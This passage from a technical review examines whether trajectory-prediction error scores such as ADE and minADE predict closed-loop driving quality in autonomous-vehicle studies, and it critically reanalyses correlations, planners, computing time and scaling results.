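On the road, unlike in a recording, a prediction can change what happens next. In the earlier highway scene, suppose one predictor forecasts that the car will stay behind the truck. The ego vehicle keeps its speed, so the car's driver sees no room to pull out and stays behind the truck. If another predictor forecasts that the car will pull out, the ego vehicle brakes, which opens a gap, and the driver pulls out.

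Both predictions come true, but a recording contains only one outcome, so one predictor has an error of several metres. Tran and colleagues use the term "dynamics gap" for this difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the system.

They attribute 77.0% of the mismatch between static ADE and driving to the dynamics gap with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages come from changes in a correlation coefficient, which would be −1 if the driving score fell in a perfectly straight line as the error rose. Switching from static to dynamic ADE moved the coefficient by 0.77 out of a total of 1.00 with RVO, and by 1.16 out of 1.65 with DESPOT. If those totals are the distances between static ADE's coefficient and −1, the coefficients were:

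| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static ADE | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Static minADE_6 | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Dynamic ADE | −0.77 | −0.51 |

The reconstructed values fit the paper's text, which reports, for example, that with RVO, minADE worked better than ADE but just missed statistical significance. With eight predictors, a coefficient must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only dynamic ADE with RVO reaches that. Tran and colleagues first describe the correlation as strong for both planners but later call the DESPOT result unsatisfactory, which seems more accurate.

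The two explanations for the mismatch with RVO must also overlap, because their percentages add up to 147%. The dynamics gap accounts for 77%, and by the same calculation, scoring the best of six paths instead of a single path accounts for 70%.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because bad driving could itself raise dynamic ADE. If the ego vehicle brakes abruptly, the people around it may brake or swerve, and their movements become harder to predict.

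Dynamic ADE also can't replace static ADE as a quick test, because measuring it requires running the whole system in a simulator, where researchers can count near misses directly. Dynamic ADE is more useful for finding out why a system drives badly.

### Computing time

In those experiments, the simulator waited for each predictor, so slow ones had no disadvantage. Tran and colleagues then ran DESPOT with three time limits. At 30 Hz the simulation ran in real time, which left about 0.03 s for each step. At 3 Hz the planner had ten times as long, and at 1 Hz thirty times as long. These are the driving scores for five of the eight predictors:

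| Predictor | Time per prediction | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

Constant velocity beat the nearest-neighbour method by 0.227 in real time but by only 0.069 with thirty times as much computing time, so about 70% of the difference came from computing time. This is probably because DESPOT makes many predictions while it searches through possible futures, so a slow predictor makes its search worse. RVO makes only one prediction per step, and its results didn't change with the extra time.

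Faster hardware would shrink this effect. But HiVT, a network that uses a map and the motion of neighbouring road users, still did slightly worse than constant velocity at 1 Hz. The difference of 0.008 over 50 scenarios could easily be chance, so the extra information seems to have given no visible benefit in this test.

In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) also imposed a time limit. They used a laptop to replay just over four hours of sensor data from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, through the car's driving software. Each predictor had 0.4 s to process all the visible pedestrians. One network, MUSE-VAE, could not produce ten paths per pedestrian in that time.

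With one predicted path per pedestrian, the constant-velocity model had an average error of 1.61 m, compared with 1.75 m to 2.59 m for the four networks. The networks were trained on other datasets with cleaner tracks, which probably explains part of their disadvantage. Zabolotnii and colleagues also use the name dynamic ADE, but their measure includes the effects of imperfect tracking and not the dynamics gap, because the pedestrians in their recordings can't react to the software.

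### What counts as good driving

The driving score in Tran and colleagues' experiment averages safety, speed and smoothness, so a higher score doesn't always mean safer driving. If one predictor leads to scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on these measures, and another leads to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the second has the higher average (0.70 against 0.63) even though the car is much less safe.

Speed is worth including because a car that never moves will rarely hit anything. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model called LAW avoided collisions in 97% of cases, mainly by stalling. But reporting safety and speed separately would reveal stalling just as well, without letting a good result on one offset a bad result on the other.

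The safety part is based on the share of time steps in which the ego vehicle comes within 1 m of another road user. It uses this threshold because DESPOT rarely caused real collisions. Passing a pedestrian at a distance of 1.1 m therefore doesn't count at any speed. Passing at 80 cm counts five times as much at 2 m/s as at 10 m/s, because it takes five times as long, even though the slower pass is surely safer.

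The experiment is therefore good evidence that static ADE can fail to predict a general driving score, but it is much weaker evidence about crashes and doesn't show how well ADE would predict them. The simulation will also make wrong predictions look less harmful than they are if its road users brake or step aside more readily than real people do.

### Better predictions with two other planners

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) used recorded traffic instead. The study selected 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, from nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs. In each scene, the ego vehicle and another road user had to avoid reaching the same place at about the same time. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so the dynamics gap can't affect these results.

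The study tested three neural networks, a smaller version of each, simple motion rules such as constant velocity, and a "perfect" predictor that supplied the recorded future. It used two planners. One used only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several paths at once and delayed choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the ego vehicle is at fault for a collision. The errors below are minADE_6 values for predictions made during the simulation.

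| Predictor | Error (m) | Score, one-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

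Bouzidi and colleagues emphasise that networks rank differently by prediction error than by driving. MTR-Mini, for example, is fifth by error but drives best when paired with the contingency planner. However, their results also suggest that lower error tends to go with better driving. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, is 0.83 with the contingency planner and 0.37 with the one-path planner.

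The correlation of 0.83 depends partly on perfect predictions, which gave the best driving, and simple motion rules, which gave the worst. Among the six networks alone, the correlation is 0.6, which could be due to chance. Reducing error from 2 m to 1 m therefore seems to improve driving with this planner, but it is unclear from these results whether reducing it from 0.98 m to 0.94 m does.

Competition results often differ by amounts that small. Bouzidi and colleagues report that the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard are less than 15 cm apart. They found that driving with the contingency planner stayed robust up to an average prediction error of about 1.3 m.

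The planner mattered at least as much as the predictor. With perfect predictions, the one-path planner scored 0.746, about the same as the contingency planner with simple motion rules, but it caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes, compared with two for the contingency planner.

Another possible cause of AutoBot's poor results with the one-path planner is the inconsistency of its predictions, which changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as those of the other full-sized networks. The planner had to keep changing its plan as a result. But Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between consistency and driving performance with either of their planners. Consistency may matter mainly to planners that commit to a single predicted path.

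In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested systems that combine prediction and planning more tightly. Replacing the systems' own predictions with the true future trajectories of the ten nearest road users did not improve the driving overall. In one scene, a planner called DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the true trajectories but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate predictions.

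They favour the explanation that these planners use predictions poorly and often fail to generate a good path. More accurate predictions can't help a planner choose a path it hasn't generated. In a scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners they show produced a path with even one.

Other evidence suggests that predictions do influence plans. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that drive without a separate prediction stage. They trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of surrounding vehicles from each network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to correct a wrong expectation, the network's plan shifted towards a safer path.

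This is more direct evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although the improvement was in the plan read from the network, not in a completed drive. They also found that although the networks drove well overall, they often registered the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions.

### A negative correlation across 9,059 scenes

*Measuring What Matters* used 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, far more than the other experiments. It tested MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer with one planner and calculated how well several error scores correlated with a driving score that combines safety, comfort and efficiency. The error scores are negated (−ADE) so that higher is better, as with the driving score. A useful error score should therefore correlate positively with the driving score and negatively with collisions.

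| Correlation | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ADE with driving | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| −ADE with collisions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GAD with driving | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva with driving | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| ED-Eva with collisions | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

GAD and ED-Eva are the paper's own scores. The correlations in the first row have the wrong sign, meaning the car drove better where the predictor's errors were larger. With thousands of scenes, chance can't explain correlations of this size. The correlations between ADE and collisions are close to zero.

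But each column describes a single predictor, so the correlations run across scenes, not across predictors. They show whether the car drives better in scenes where MTR has small errors, for example. They don't show whether replacing MTR with a more accurate predictor would improve the driving, which is what someone choosing a predictor needs to know. A made-up example shows how different the two answers can be:

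| Scene | Predictor | ADE | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queue | P | 0.5 m | 0.6 |
| Slow queue | Q | 1.0 m | 0.5 |
| Open road | P | 3.0 m | 0.9 |
| Open road | Q | 4.0 m | 0.8 |

For each predictor, the car drives better in the scene where prediction errors are larger. But in both scenes, P is more accurate than Q and the car drives better with P. Something similar may have happened in the real data, because in slow traffic prediction errors stay small while the ego vehicle makes little progress and has to brake often. The detailed results fit this explanation, since smaller errors went with lower efficiency and more discomfort.

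The paper's alternative, ED-Eva, combines accuracy with the diversity of the predictions:

ED-Eva = P × GAD + (1 − P) × (−ADE)

P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. GAD (GMM-Area Diversity) measures how widely the predicted positions spread. At each time step, software fits a mixture of bell curves to the positions and calculates the area of an ellipse that extends one standard deviation from its centre in each direction, leaving out the factor π. If the positions have a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, GAD is 2 × 0.5 = 1 m². The reasoning is that a planner needs predictions of many possible futures at a busy junction, while accuracy is enough on a quiet road.

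ED-Eva's correlations with driving performance all have the right sign, but they are weak: the highest, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation between scenes. GAD alone has a strongly positive correlation for AutoBot and strongly negative ones for the other two models, so diversity alone doesn't reliably predict driving performance. The GAD score also improves with any spread in the predicted paths, even if it includes paths that no driver would take.

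ED-Eva may also partly measure the scene instead of the predictor. GAD is never negative and −ADE is never positive, so the score tends to rise with P whatever the predictions are. With a GAD of 0.35 m² and an ADE of 2 m, the score is −1.8 if P is 0.1 and +0.1 if P is 0.9. Testing how well P alone correlates with driving performance would show how much the predictions add to the score's correlation. The formula also adds square metres to metres, so switching to feet would change the balance between diversity and accuracy.

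### The ego vehicle's own plan

Many studies that question ADE evaluate the ego vehicle's plan, not predictions of surrounding vehicles. They use the same formula to measure the distance between the plan and the path a human driver took. While a surrounding vehicle's recorded path is what actually happened, the human driver's path is only one acceptable choice for the ego vehicle. If the human overtook a cyclist and the plan is to wait behind, the displacement error may reach 20 m even though the plan is safe.

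*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses ADE in closed-loop tests to measure similarity to human driving, not accuracy. Such results are only indirect evidence about predictors.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For seven systems, they compared how far the planned path was from the human driver's path with the closed-loop driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

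UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 m) but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 m. TCP had by far the largest error, 1.70 m, and the worst driving score. The paper gives a Spearman correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the seven pairs in its table give −0.14. Neither is statistically significant. With only seven systems, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant, so this test could easily miss a moderate relationship between error and driving.

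Another open-loop score, NAVSIM's PDM score, did much better. It checks a 4 s plan for collisions, leaving the road, short times to collision, progress and comfort. Across eight systems, its correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.90. This suggests that measuring only distance from the human path is a bigger problem than using recordings.

Progress was the part of the PDM score that correlated best with the driving score (0.83), while collision avoidance reached only 0.45. All eight systems avoided collisions in about 98% to 99.5% of the tests, which left little difference to measure. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but ranked only fifth in closed loop, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A metric can therefore correlate strongly with a driving score without correlating strongly with safety.

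Small deviations can also add up once a system acts on its own output. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained the same network in two ways to predict the ego vehicle's path. They trained one version only on recorded situations, and the other also on continuing from positions that its own earlier predictions had led to. On nuScenes, the two versions had nearly equal errors for a single prediction, with a minADE of 1.14 m and 1.15 m.

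When the network made a new prediction every half second and the ego vehicle followed it, the first version collided in 3.95% of cases and the second in 3.08%. Comparing their single-prediction errors would not have shown this difference.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that, for a model called VaVAM, plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 m) than plans from completed drives (2.0 m). The comparison is across different scenes, so slow, crowded streets could account for both the smaller distances and the collisions.

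A second result in the same paper avoids that problem because it compares the same scenes before and after the plans were adjusted by a few centimetres. The adjustment raised VaVAM's driving score by 16.5 points and UniAD's by 9.5, although it moved UniAD's plans slightly further from the human path. This may be partly because the dangerous part of a plan is often in the middle. At 2.5 s, 8.2% of plans intersected an obstacle, compared with 3.5% at the end, so a final displacement error would miss many of these intersections.

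Training on open-loop data can make driving worse. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, further open-loop training raised AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests from 36% to 75%. Further training in closed loop reduced it to 12%. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that displacement errors alone provide only limited evidence of safe driving.

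### Larger versions of the same model

The best evidence in favour of open-loop scores comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with the same basic design, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power used for training, the training loss and minADE both fell steadily. (The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the recorded movements, much like NLL.)

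Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly retrained models from this series to plan the ego vehicle's path and tested them in 30 s simulations, where some road users replayed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenarios also fell as training compute grew, following a similar curve. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

A scenario counted as failed if the ego vehicle collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The total doesn't separate these, so a fall in failures doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. The same network did both the predicting and the planning, so the experiment changed the planner along with the predictor. It shows that a larger model of this kind is better at both, but not that better predictions improve an existing planner.

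Waymo did not test whether this relationship holds between models with different designs, although Wang, Jiang and colleagues write that Waymo found it does not. Waymo noted that earlier studies that found no relationship had compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals, any of which could affect driving separately from prediction error. This is a reasonable explanation of the conflicting results, but testing it would require comparing several families of models in the same simulator.

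Even within one family of models, a smaller error doesn't guarantee better driving. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger error, yet it did at least as well with both of Bouzidi and colleagues' planners. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini collided in one of 50 scenes and MTR in four, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo's models varied more than a hundredfold in size, so differences in their driving were probably much easier to detect. A developer who sees a large drop in error between two versions of the same model has more reason to expect better driving than someone comparing two unrelated models whose errors differ by a few centimetres on a leaderboard.
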